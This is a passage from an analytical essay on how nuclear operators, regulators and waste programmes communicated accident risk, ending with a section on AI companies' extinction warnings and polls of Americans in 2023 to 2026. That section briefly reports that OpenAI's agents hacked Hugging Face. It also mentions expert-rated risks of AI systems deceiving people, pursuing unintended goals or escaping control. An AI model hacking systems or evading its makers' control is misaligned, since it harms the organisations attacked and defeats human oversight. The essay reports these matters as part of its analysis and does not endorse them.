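Inquiries examine only places where something went wrong. The safety myth alone cannot explain why one plant melted down and others did not, because all of Japan's nuclear companies operated under it. Two other plants, one further up the coast and one further down, make useful comparisons.

Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea after a senior engineer who knew the region's history of tsunamis insisted on the extra height. All three reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, south of Fukushima, the prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, and the plant's owner raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. The builders had not finished sealing the wall, so the plant lost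 one of its three emergency generators, but the other two powered the reactor's cooling.

Neither company had told its neighbours that a meltdown was possible, yet both prepared better than TEPCO. This is direct evidence that denial does not make mitigation impossible, though it may still make mitigation depend more on luck, such as having one stubborn engineer or a prefecture that publishes its own figures. The work at Tokai also cost far less than the wall TEPCO had priced, so Tokai's managers faced an easier decision.

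TEPCO compares itself with France and the United States, which kept improving their defences after it stopped in 2002. After a flood at its Le Blayais plant, the French state company raised the flood defences there, sealed rooms containing vital equipment and reviewed its other plants. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States ordered plants to prepare for losing a large area to fire or explosion. Japan took neither step. But both countries were responding to events at home, while TEPCO would have had to learn from events abroad. When Japan had its own accident in 1999, a runaway nuclear reaction at a fuel factory in Tokaimura that killed two workers, it passed an emergency preparedness law within three months. People may learn more from accidents at home, however candid they are.

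The American order poses another problem for the organisational claim. The improvised cooling at Fukushima, with fire engines pumping in water and batteries reviving instruments, closely resembled what the American regulator had required since 2002. It had imposed the requirement largely in secret, because the details would have helped terrorists, and TEPCO gives this secrecy as part of the reason it missed the measures. So the precautions that might have helped most at Fukushima came from a regulator that told the public very little about them. But the regulator had not denied the danger. American officials had conceded since Three Mile Island that a core could melt, so buying pumps for that event did not contradict anything they had said.

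## Programmes that told the public an accident was possible

Researchers cannot run the same nuclear programme twice, once with frank officials and once with reassuring ones, so the nearest substitute is to compare programmes that took different approaches. Unlike the experiments, these comparisons cover decades, large sums of money and real anger. Their weakness is that the programmes differ in many ways besides what officials said.

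### Advertising Yucca Mountain

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and many countries with reactors plan to bury it deep underground. In 1987 the US Congress dropped candidate sites in Texas and Washington state and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of compressed volcanic ash about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, but the government had tested about a hundred atomic weapons above ground there.

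Most Nevadans opposed the nuclear waste repository long before anyone advertised it. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman) reports that the share who would vote against it rose from 69.4% in 1989 to 80.2% in March 1991. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991) reports that 85 to 90% of people who doubted that the Department of Energy would disclose accidents opposed the repository, compared with a third of the few who strongly trusted the department to do so.

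In autumn 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began running television advertisements in Nevada that offered the usual reassurance about nuclear waste. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask, and the cask survived. In others, government scientists explained that the waste could not explode.

The industry's own pollsters checked the results after three weeks. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), an article critical of the industry, quotes their finding that fewer than 15% of people who had seen the advertisements said they had become more supportive, while 32% said they had become less supportive. Then a utility executive leaked the campaign plan. *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, 1991) describes a three-year, $8.7 million effort that would provide "air cover" for friendly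 politicians, although an industry official had just testified that its only purpose was to inform and educate. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys started parodying the advertisements, and a restaurant put a tomato through the cask tests to prove the tomato's quality.

Mushkatel and Pijawka (1992), in *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 701 people in the Las Vegas area the following summer. Among those who had seen the advertisements, 3.3% said they now trusted the government more to build the repository, and almost 41% said they trusted it less. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C.K. Mertz, in *The Nevada initiative* (1993), blamed the campaign's failure on its managers' misunderstanding of the dispute, the exposed attempt at covert manipulation and, above all, an existing lack of trust.

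The campaign clearly failed to persuade people. Whether it did harm is less certain, because people who already dislike a project will readily say that an advertisement for it made them like it less. Polls that measured opposition itself show no jump after the campaign began.

| Date | People polled | Against the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Nevadans | 69.4% |
| March 1991 | Nevadans | 80.2% |
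| November 1991, three weeks into the advertising | Nevadans | 73.8% |
| Summer 1992 | Las Vegas area | 74% |
| 1994 | Nevadans | 69% |
| October 2004 | Nevadans | almost 77% |

The 1994 figure comes from a poll for the state's nuclear waste office, reported by the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994), and the last from the Las Vegas Sun's *Survey*. The questions and pollsters varied, so the polls don't show that the advertisements caused the dip either. Most Nevadans had probably made up their minds before the advertisements ran.

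Mushkatel and Pijawka also asked what the Energy Department could do to gain trust. About a quarter of the answers were that it could do nothing. The most common suggestions were to be honest about the risks (19%) and to be more open with information (17%). Only 6 of the 643 answers mentioned giving control of the site to state or local government. But when the interviewers proposed more control for the public or the state, 63% said it would improve their trust at least somewhat, and 64% said the same of more access to information. In the *1991 Nevada Survey*, over 90% said that Nevadans should have the final say. People in Nevada evidently wanted both candour and control, but these answers don't show which would do more to build trust. The respondents were also predicting how they would react to changes they had not experienced.

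The department's promises may have affected the engineering too. Slovic and his colleagues cite a 1990 critique by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council charged that the department had misled the public with promises of unattainable safety by insisting on doing everything right the first time. It wanted engineers to be free to change the design as they learned more about the rock. If officials have promised perfection, each change looks like an admission of error. TEPCO later described much the same problem in its own analysis of Fukushima.

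Nevada's governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and the spent fuel remains at the power plants.

### Volunteers in Sweden and Finland

Sweden started out much as America did. In the 1980s SKB, a company that the Swedish nuclear industry set up to deal with its waste, sent drilling crews to places that had not invited them, and local protests stopped the work at several. In 1992 it instead wrote to all 286 municipalities to ask whether any would let it study their area. Municipalities can veto a repository, although the government may override them in exceptional cases.

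Storuman and Malå, two small northern towns without reactors, allowed studies and then held referendums. About 70% of voters in Storuman and 54% in Malå voted against SKB continuing. In 2002, Tierp's council narrowly voted against taking part. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the two municipalities that stayed in the process to the end, already had nuclear plants. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, its council voted in favour by 38 to 7 in 2020, and the government approved the repository in January 2022. Construction began in 2025.

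Finland studied four sites in detail. Its 1987 nuclear law gives the host municipality an absolute veto. In surveys in the late 1990s, most respondents were in favour in the two candidate municipalities with reactors and against in the two without. The council of Eurajoki, which has the Olkiluoto plant, voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and parliament agreed the next year with three votes against.

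Both countries published their safety cases, the technical arguments that a repository will keep people safe. SKB's 2011 version covers a million years and examines how its copper canisters might fail, including through corrosion and earthquakes. It compares the results with a legal limit of about a one-in-a-million chance of harm per year for the most exposed people. Chemists in Stockholm disputed the company's assumptions about how fast copper corrodes, and in 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had settled the matter. Swedish law also gave municipalities and environmental groups money from the industry's waste fund to examine the evidence themselves.

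Östhammar's council voted yes two years after the court's criticism. This is the best evidence from siting for the trust claim, because the company kept its local support after it exposed its case to hostile experts and suffered a public setback. However, the admission concerned a canister leaking thousands of years from now, which is much less frightening than a meltdown next year.

Several other differences could explain why Östhammar and Eurajoki accepted what Nevada refused.

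| | Yucca Mountain | Östhammar | Eurajoki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants nearby | None in the state | Forsmark, since 1980 | Olkiluoto, since the late 1970s |
| Veto | State's, but Congress could override it | Municipality's, with rare exceptions | Municipality's, absolute |
| Money | $10–20 million a year if Nevada gave up its veto | A quarter of a 1.5–2 billion kronor package (roughly $200 million) | Property tax and help towards a home for the elderly |
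| How it became the site | Congress eliminated the others | Agreed to studies | Agreed to host |

Compensation worked differently in Sweden and Nevada. SKB's package gave three-quarters to Oskarshamn, the town not chosen for the repository, because the chosen town would get the jobs. That made the payments look less like a bribe. In Nevada, EHS Today's *Nevadans Want State to Continue Fight against Nuclear Repository* (2002) reported that 65% wanted the state to keep fighting and 31% wanted a deal. Two years later, 69% did not trust the Energy Department to honour any deal it made. The effect of compensation on acceptance therefore depends on whether people believe the payer.

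Nevadans also started with less trust in government. In the Las Vegas survey, 34% said they could almost never trust the federal government to do what was right, and 56% said they could only some of the time. Swedes and Finns are among the most trusting people in Europe, of one another and of public institutions.

Asking for volunteers also makes a programme look persuasive even if it persuades nobody. Suppose that support for a repository averaged 40% across Sweden's 286 municipalities, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the figures followed a bell curve, the most favourable municipality would be expected to have about 83% support. SKB did not choose its site by popularity, but this invented example shows that high support in the chosen town is partly a result of the search, so it is weak evidence of how far candour changed anyone's mind.

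Experience elsewhere suggests that a town's willingness matters a great deal. The same Energy Department that failed in Nevada opened a repository for nuclear weapons waste in 1999 near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where local leaders had invited the project as the potash mines declined. Canada also asked for volunteers, and in 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario between Ignace, a small town far from any reactor, and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. In Ignace 77% had voted in favour, compared with 51% in the other finalist, South Bruce, which is close to one of the world's largest nuclear plants. Living beside reactors helps explain the Nordic results, but a town can accept a repository without it.

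### French officials after Fukushima

French officials damaged their reputation in 1986, when the state's radiation protection service played down the fallout from Chernobyl over France. French people still joke that the cloud stopped at the border. In 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, André-Claude Lacoste, then head of the nuclear safety authority, said that nobody could guarantee there would never be a nuclear accident in France. His successor, Pierre-Franck Chevet, said in 2016 that people had to imagine an accident like the one at Fukushima happening in Europe.

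The state power company, EDF, then created a rapid-response force of about 300 people who can bring pumps and generators to any of its plants. It also added a heavily protected diesel generator at each reactor, although the last ones came about two years late. In 2014 the government published a national plan for a major nuclear accident. In 2019 it extended the distribution of iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, from residents within 10 kilometres of a plant to those within 20 kilometres.

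The French case is consistent with the organisational claim, but the Fukushima accident had probably made most of this work unavoidable. Every European Union country with reactors ran safety checks afterwards, whatever its officials said, and France had been improving its flood defences since 1999. The evidence for the public-support claim is mixed. In the 2016 distribution, only about half the people living within 10 kilometres of a plant collected their iodine tablets, although this was a free and easy precaution and officials had warned that an accident was possible.

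French acceptance of nuclear power fell and then recovered. In June 2011 the polling company Ifop found that 77% of people wanted to give it up, most of them gradually over 25 or 30 years. In September 2022, as Russian gas supplies collapsed, Ifop found that about 65% favoured building new reactors. The regulators' bluntness did not prevent the recovery, but it probably did not cause it either, since energy prices explain the swing better, as they do in the United States.

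Regulators may also find it easier than operators to be blunt about danger. The Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain?*, a British parliamentary report from 2012, cites evidence that people usually trust government scientists less than independent scientists but more than industry. People doubt that regulators are independent of the companies, and a regulator that admits danger shows that it is. When an operator makes the same admission, listeners may hear only that its plant is dangerous.

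### Japan's regulator declines to say "safe"

Before 2011, Japanese officials avoided even a technical admission of risk. Many countries set safety goals, which state the highest acceptable chance of death or of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its draft goals to public meetings around the country in 1982. It heard 124 statements, in which some speakers called the goals "window dressing", and adopted a final version in 1986. A Japanese committee that included social scientists and consumer groups drafted similar goals in the 2000s, but the government's safety commission received them and never endorsed them. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021) attributes this to experts' fear of how the public would react to an official statement that reactors carried a "mortality risk".

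The goals were an internal tool for deciding how much protection to build, and officials left them unused to avoid saying in public what they measured. This is unusually direct support for the organisational claim. It is harder to show that using the goals would have changed anything at Fukushima, since they depend on someone having calculated the risk from tsunamis.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced Japan's old nuclear regulators in 2012 and held most of its meetings in public. In July 2014 it found that the Sendai plant, in the south of the country, met its new rules, the first plant to do so. The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said that it had checked whether the plant complied with the rules, but that he would not say the plant was safe.

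The statement was honest, but it left unclear who had decided that Sendai was safe enough. The government said that it would restart the reactors that passed the authority's review, so each could say that the other had made the decision. Residents who wanted an answer got none, though nearly everyone agreed that some risk remained. Polls at the time showed majorities against restarting reactors. The governor of Kagoshima, the local prefecture, consented in November 2014, and the first Sendai reactor restarted in August 2015.

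Critics think the new system has produced its own form of reassurance. The authority has called its rules the world's strictest. In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion to a ten-year review of the accident's lessons, Kazuto Suzuki compares the rules to homework. The regulator sets the tasks, the company completes them, and everyone assumes that a pass means safety, which he calls a "new safety myth". He concedes that the rules assume an accident is possible, but local governments can pass their part by submitting an evacuation manual, which helps little if the accident differs from the one in the manual. An institution can therefore admit a risk while its procedures encourage people to forget it.

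By early 2026 Japan had restarted 15 of its 33 usable reactors. In February 2023, after energy prices had soared, a poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper found 51% in favour of restarts and 42% against, its first majority in favour since the accident. In 2024 the authority rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it. The authority's public meetings and its chairmen's frankness did not guarantee that companies would be honest. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant.

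### TEPCO's risk communicators

TEPCO's *Nuclear Reform* sets out the slogan the company adopted after the accident, that it should be safer today than yesterday and safer tomorrow than today. The slogan rules out absolute safety, since a perfectly safe plant could not become safer. The company also appointed risk communicators, whose job included collecting bad news from engineers and urging managers to publish it.

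Within two years the system failed. For about ten months, TEPCO did not publish its measurements of radioactive rainwater running through a drainage channel at Fukushima Daiichi. Its *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2015) explains that middle managers knew the company had already announced the contamination and its plan to clean the channel, so they thought the readings could wait until they showed the clean-up working. Nobody gave the readings to the risk communicators. The company had a policy of frankness and staff to carry it out, but it still withheld bad data because its engineers wanted to present a problem and its solution together. TEPCO responded with a rule to publish all its radiation measurements at the site, which left managers less to decide.

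TEPCO had meanwhile asked people it dealt with whether its communication had improved over the previous year, on a scale from −3 to +3. On the quality and quantity of its information, the average was +1.6 in the Tokyo area and +1.5 in Niigata, but only +0.2 in Fukushima. Only 15 people answered from Fukushima, and the news about the drain probably affected some of them. One wrote that the news had come out just when things seemed to be getting better. The pattern fits the asymmetry principle, but the sample is too small to prove much.

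The main test of TEPCO's reputation was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata, the world's largest nuclear plant. The nuclear regulator approved two of its reactors in 2017, barred TEPCO from operating the plant in 2021 over security lapses, and lifted the ban in late 2023. In autumn 2025, after more than a decade of reform at the company, a prefectural survey found that about 60% of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. TEPCO promised the prefecture 100 billion yen over ten years. The governor agreed to the restart that November, the assembly backed him, and a reactor started up in January 2026.

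### Worst cases at chemical plants

Congress required American chemical companies to acknowledge the worst accidents they could have. Under a 1990 law, factories, water works and other sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to file a risk management plan by mid-1999, and about 15,000 did. Each site with a toxic gas had to assume that its largest container would empty in ten minutes on a day with little wind. It then had to calculate how far a harmful cloud could travel and count the people living within that distance in any direction.

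The count is higher than the number of people one accident would reach, because the wind blows in one direction at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cloud could travel 5 miles and that 1,000 people live in each square mile. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, so the company reports 79,000 people. If the cloud covers a twelfth of the circle, it reaches about 6,500 people, many of whom could shelter indoors. The plan did not have to give the odds of the accident, whereas the *Reactor Safety Study*'s summary emphasised tiny odds.

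Under the rule, companies that wanted a smaller circle also had to change something physical. They could count barriers that work by themselves, such as a wall around a tank, but not alarms or sprinklers that might fail. Storing less of the chemical was the surest way to shrink the circle.

*Caught in the toxic impact zone*, a guide for companies, lists industry's fears, including mass panic and neighbours who would use the occasion to drive it out of town. Peter Sandman's main example of the seesaw comes from meetings held under this rule. In *Worst Case Scenarios* he also cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies, which found that telling neighbours what to do in an emergency, and what the plant and emergency crews would do, tended to calm them. They even came to think the worst case was less likely.

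*Communicating Worst‐Case Scenarios* (Johnson and Chess, 2003) reports a less favourable response from plant neighbours who were shown a hypothetical worst case in focus groups and surveys. They doubted that industry and government were competent or trustworthy, and extra text on how accidents would be managed did not reassure them. The two results may differ because the institute's research included advice that residents could follow, while the extra text relied on trust in managers they doubted. Respondents still welcomed the information, wanted it from their local plants, and reacted very positively to the idea of a community group that would review plant safety.

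Together these studies make it unlikely that describing a worst case causes panic. They provide weaker evidence that it builds trust, and almost none on whether trust survives an accident. Calm neighbours may also be less likely to press for smaller tanks.

The disclosure was brief, because the FBI warned that worst-case data on the internet would help terrorists choose targets, and Congress restricted access in August 1999. Companies still had to hold a public meeting or, if they were small, post a notice. Members of the public who wanted the full calculations had to visit a federal reading room, where they could take notes but not make copies. The restrictions had a real security purpose, but they also made it unlikely that someone moving to a town in 2005 would learn what the neighbours had heard in 2000.

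Fear of attack prompted some of the best-known mitigation. Within months of September 11, 2001, the main sewage works in Washington, D.C., which had kept chlorine gas in railway tank cars, switched to a form of bleach that cannot release a cloud of the gas. Its managers did not need a campaign by neighbours to persuade them. The worst-case calculations may still have helped, because sites across the country had already had to work out how many people each tank put at risk. That would fit a version of the organisational claim in which an acknowledgement is useful because it informs the organisation itself.

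### A panel at San Onofre

The San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California closed permanently in 2013. Its operator, Southern California Edison, set up a volunteer panel, mostly of local elected officials, to discuss the dismantling. David Victor, a political scientist who chaired the panel, described the results in the National Academies' *Lessons from Other Industries* (2022). He thought the panel's conversations were more open because it had no power over the operator.

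Many residents were surprised to learn that the spent fuel was staying because the country had nowhere to send it. When the panel explained this, people asked how long the steel canisters on the beach would last. As a direct result, according to Victor, the operator began an intensive study of how the industry monitors and looks after its canisters. The plant also started publishing radiation readings in real time.

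This is a rare case in which the whole sequence is visible. The operator disclosed an unwelcome fact, residents asked about it, and the operator did safety work it had not planned. The case supports the public-support claim on a small scale, but the risk was modest and a study of canisters costs far less than a sea wall.

The panel's gains were also fragile. In August 2018 workers lowering a canister left it resting on a ledge about 18 feet above the floor of its vault, without the slings that should have held it. The public learned of this when a safety worker described it at a panel meeting. Victor says the incident set relations back several steps and that the company had to overhaul its communication and operations. The worker's account made the failure public before the operator chose to disclose it, which hurt trust in the short run but was good for safety.

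### Words, control and earlier trust

In the mid-1960s, a committee of advisers to the American reactor programme concluded that a melted core in the new, larger reactors could break through the containment building. In the National Academies' *The Nuclear Industry's Record of Public Engagement* (2022), the historian Thomas Wellock explains that this forced the Atomic Energy Commission to admit that a disaster was possible, and that trust fell as critics seized on the admission. The commission had spent years assuring people that its designs would contain any accident, so critics could use the admission to show that those assurances were wrong. The case is therefore better evidence that a late admission damages trust than that an early one would have.

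Trust could also cause candour. An institution that people already trust loses little by admitting a danger, while a distrusted one expects its opponents to use any admission against it. If so, frank programmes would be more trusted than reassuring ones even if frankness did nothing to build trust. This objection applies to the Swedish case and to any comparison between Sweden and Nevada.

Comparisons within one country are fairer because trust in the national government is roughly the same throughout. SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, made much the same case to Malå and Östhammar, but only Östhammar accepted. The US Energy Department was equally unpopular in Washington when it opened a repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and when it failed to open one in Nevada. In both countries, local conditions affected the outcome more than the message did. The places that accepted had an economic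 reason to say yes and leaders who wanted the project.

The evidence for local control is stronger than the evidence for communication alone. A description of accident management did not sway people living near plants, but they liked the idea of overseeing it themselves. The Nevada Appeal's *Survey shows most Americans oppose Yucca Mountain* reports a 2007 national survey in which 19% of Americans thought the country should use the site and another 25% thought so only if Nevada agreed. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan, speaking at the same workshop as Victor, said that a fair process predicts the fate of wind and solar projects better than fair payments do. Victor replied that this might be partly because a fair process is easier to spot.

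Control and candour are hard to separate, though, because control tends to produce candour. A company that a town can refuse has to answer questions, and a town with money for its own experts will ask better ones. SKB needed a council's vote, which is partly why it published a safety case that its critics could attack. Congress could override Nevada's veto, however, so the industry's council needed only to soften opposition, and it hired political consultants.

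Local control also has limits where trust is missing. By custom, a Japanese nuclear plant needs the governor's consent to restart, and Niigata's governor gave it while most residents doubted that the plant was ready. Some communities will use a power to refuse, so if every country copied the Swedish rules, some countries would find no community willing to volunteer.

M.V. Ramana, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, proposed a procedure at the National Academies workshop that would give the public a real choice. Officials would discuss one proposed plant, admit that an accident there was possible, explain the benefits, and then listen. He doubted that governments in a hurry to build would do it. John Downer, also at the workshop, predicted that if the industry were completely open, the public would probably choose another source of energy, if only because reactors cost so much. A government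 that adopted Ramana's procedure would have to be willing to accept that choice.

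## AI companies' warnings and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

Nuclear operators and officials mostly admitted that a disaster was possible only after an accident or under pressure from critics. The heads of the leading AI companies have volunteered that their own products might one day wipe out humanity, and the odds they give are often far higher than those in any reactor study. In the United States, the loudest reassurance comes from the president. AI therefore shows what happens when an industry warns early and the head of government denies the danger. There has been no AI catastrophe, so it is not yet possible to tell whether such warnings preserve trust after one.

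### From one sentence in 2023 to September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not estimate the probability of extinction or say what the signatories would do about the danger.

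Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Both remarks appear in an Associated Press story by Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The warnings peaked in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that called for a pause before "superhuman" systems escaped their makers' control. Evan Hubinger, a scientist also at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, as Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called the most advanced American models dangerous and said the models needed regulation and independent testing before release.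 The executives made this case in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Hubinger's 10% chance that everybody dies, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 in 95 a year. The worst accident in the *Reactor Safety Study*, with some 48,000 deaths, had a chance of about 1 in 2.3 million a year across all the world's reactors. Hubinger's figure is about 24,000 times as high. That is hardly a tail risk, and anyone who believes the figure has good reason to want development stopped rather than made a little safer.

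On 14 September, President Donald Trump responded to the warnings in a series of posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes one in which he called the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax. He compared such fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation.

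Trump's administration was nevertheless taking some steps to reduce the danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency that President Joe Biden created in 2023 and Trump kept, was already evaluating some companies' models. Two weeks after the posts, Trump announced that the companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by outsiders and stricter internal controls. A government can evidently deny a risk in public while taking some steps to reduce it, which counts against the strongest form of the organisational claim. But the steps were modest, since the agreement took the place of new federal rules and depended on companies that had already admitted the danger.

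### What the experts estimate

The executives' figures are not far outside the range of expert opinion, but that range is very wide, partly because people have estimated different things. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half said 5% or less, but the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. If 80 out of 100 researchers said 5%, for example, the other 20 would have to average 61%.

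The largest recent study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, over three rounds, 272 experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put 18 of the 24 above 10%. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

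| Who made the estimate | What would happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe on a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
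| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Hubinger | AI wipes out humanity | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Amodei | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | No limit | 25% |

The panel's figure is at least 60 times the tournaments' figures for the same year, largely because the panel defined a catastrophe much more loosely. Its definition covered any event that caused a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or equivalent damage to things like democracy. Fukushima's clean-up costs alone came close to the financial threshold. A headline reporting that experts see a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a 20% chance of extinction.

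Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because they did not ask about them jointly and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Assuming independence would overstate the chance of a catastrophe here, although it understated the chance of reactor meltdowns.

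Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who choose to study a danger may be inclined to think it large. Sjöberg suspected that nuclear engineers were inclined to think the risks in their field small. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Nuclear engineers can check their estimates against the accident record. AI has no such record for catastrophes, so an executive who quotes 10% or 25% is reporting a degree of confidence that nobody can check.

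The panel was more useful on mitigation. Asked to assume that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the experts lowered their estimates to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They assigned the most responsibility to developers and governments and judged the public and AI users the most exposed. The description of those efforts was brief, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Still, a company could use such a result to tell people how large the danger is and roughly how much an effort would reduce it, which neither the 2023 statement nor a bare "1 in 4" does.

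### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about the danger from AI in four September 2026 polls. The most detailed, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
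| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Guardrails for AI systems | 74% very important, 17% somewhat important |

The first question was whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, wording that invites people to say yes. Someone may be somewhat concerned about a possibility they consider very remote. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

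Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll that asked 2,064 adults online, from 13 to 15 September, how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. On these answers, many people are more pessimistic than the researchers of 2023, most of whom gave low odds.

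In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

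Poll answers about AI competition differ depending on whether people have to choose between competition and safety. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought staying ahead of China was important, but that it was unclear how they ranked this against safety. Reuters and Ipsos had asked people to make a similar choice, and 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more, while 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world did.

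### Whether the warnings moved opinion

To measure how a warning affected public opinion, pollsters must have asked the same question before and after it. The table lists the questions they repeated.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
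| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) |

The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closest to isolating the effect of the September warnings, because its two polls were only a month apart. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two could differ by as much as 4 points by chance (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2). The 3-point rise may therefore be noise, although 39% was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. People are unlikely to have missed the news, because 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

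Quinnipiac asked its question on harm and good over a longer and more eventful period, during which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but opinion barely moved. The clearest change was in opposition to local data centres, which grew by 7 points, when chance could explain a change of about 5. Claims Journal attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices.

The longest series had already risen by June, before the hack and the September warnings. Pew asked about concern and excitement, not trust, though Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, takes its figures to mean that people trust AI less the more they see of it. In the same survey, 71% of the 3,488 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Five years of warnings from executives may have contributed to the rise in concern, but so may many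 other things.

Pollsters have changed the wording of questions about extinction too often to establish a firm trend. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in the extinction statement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that about 60% of people in various polls up to 2025 said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share changed little over time. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 may therefore reflect a modest rise, or only a question that was easier to agree with.

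The earlier data are weakest for trust. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In June 2025 it questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought that they did. So more than a year before the September warnings, distrust was already more common than trust. But four of the five countries were European and the wording differed from Quinnipiac's, so the gap between this result and Quinnipiac's 74% does not show that trust fell.

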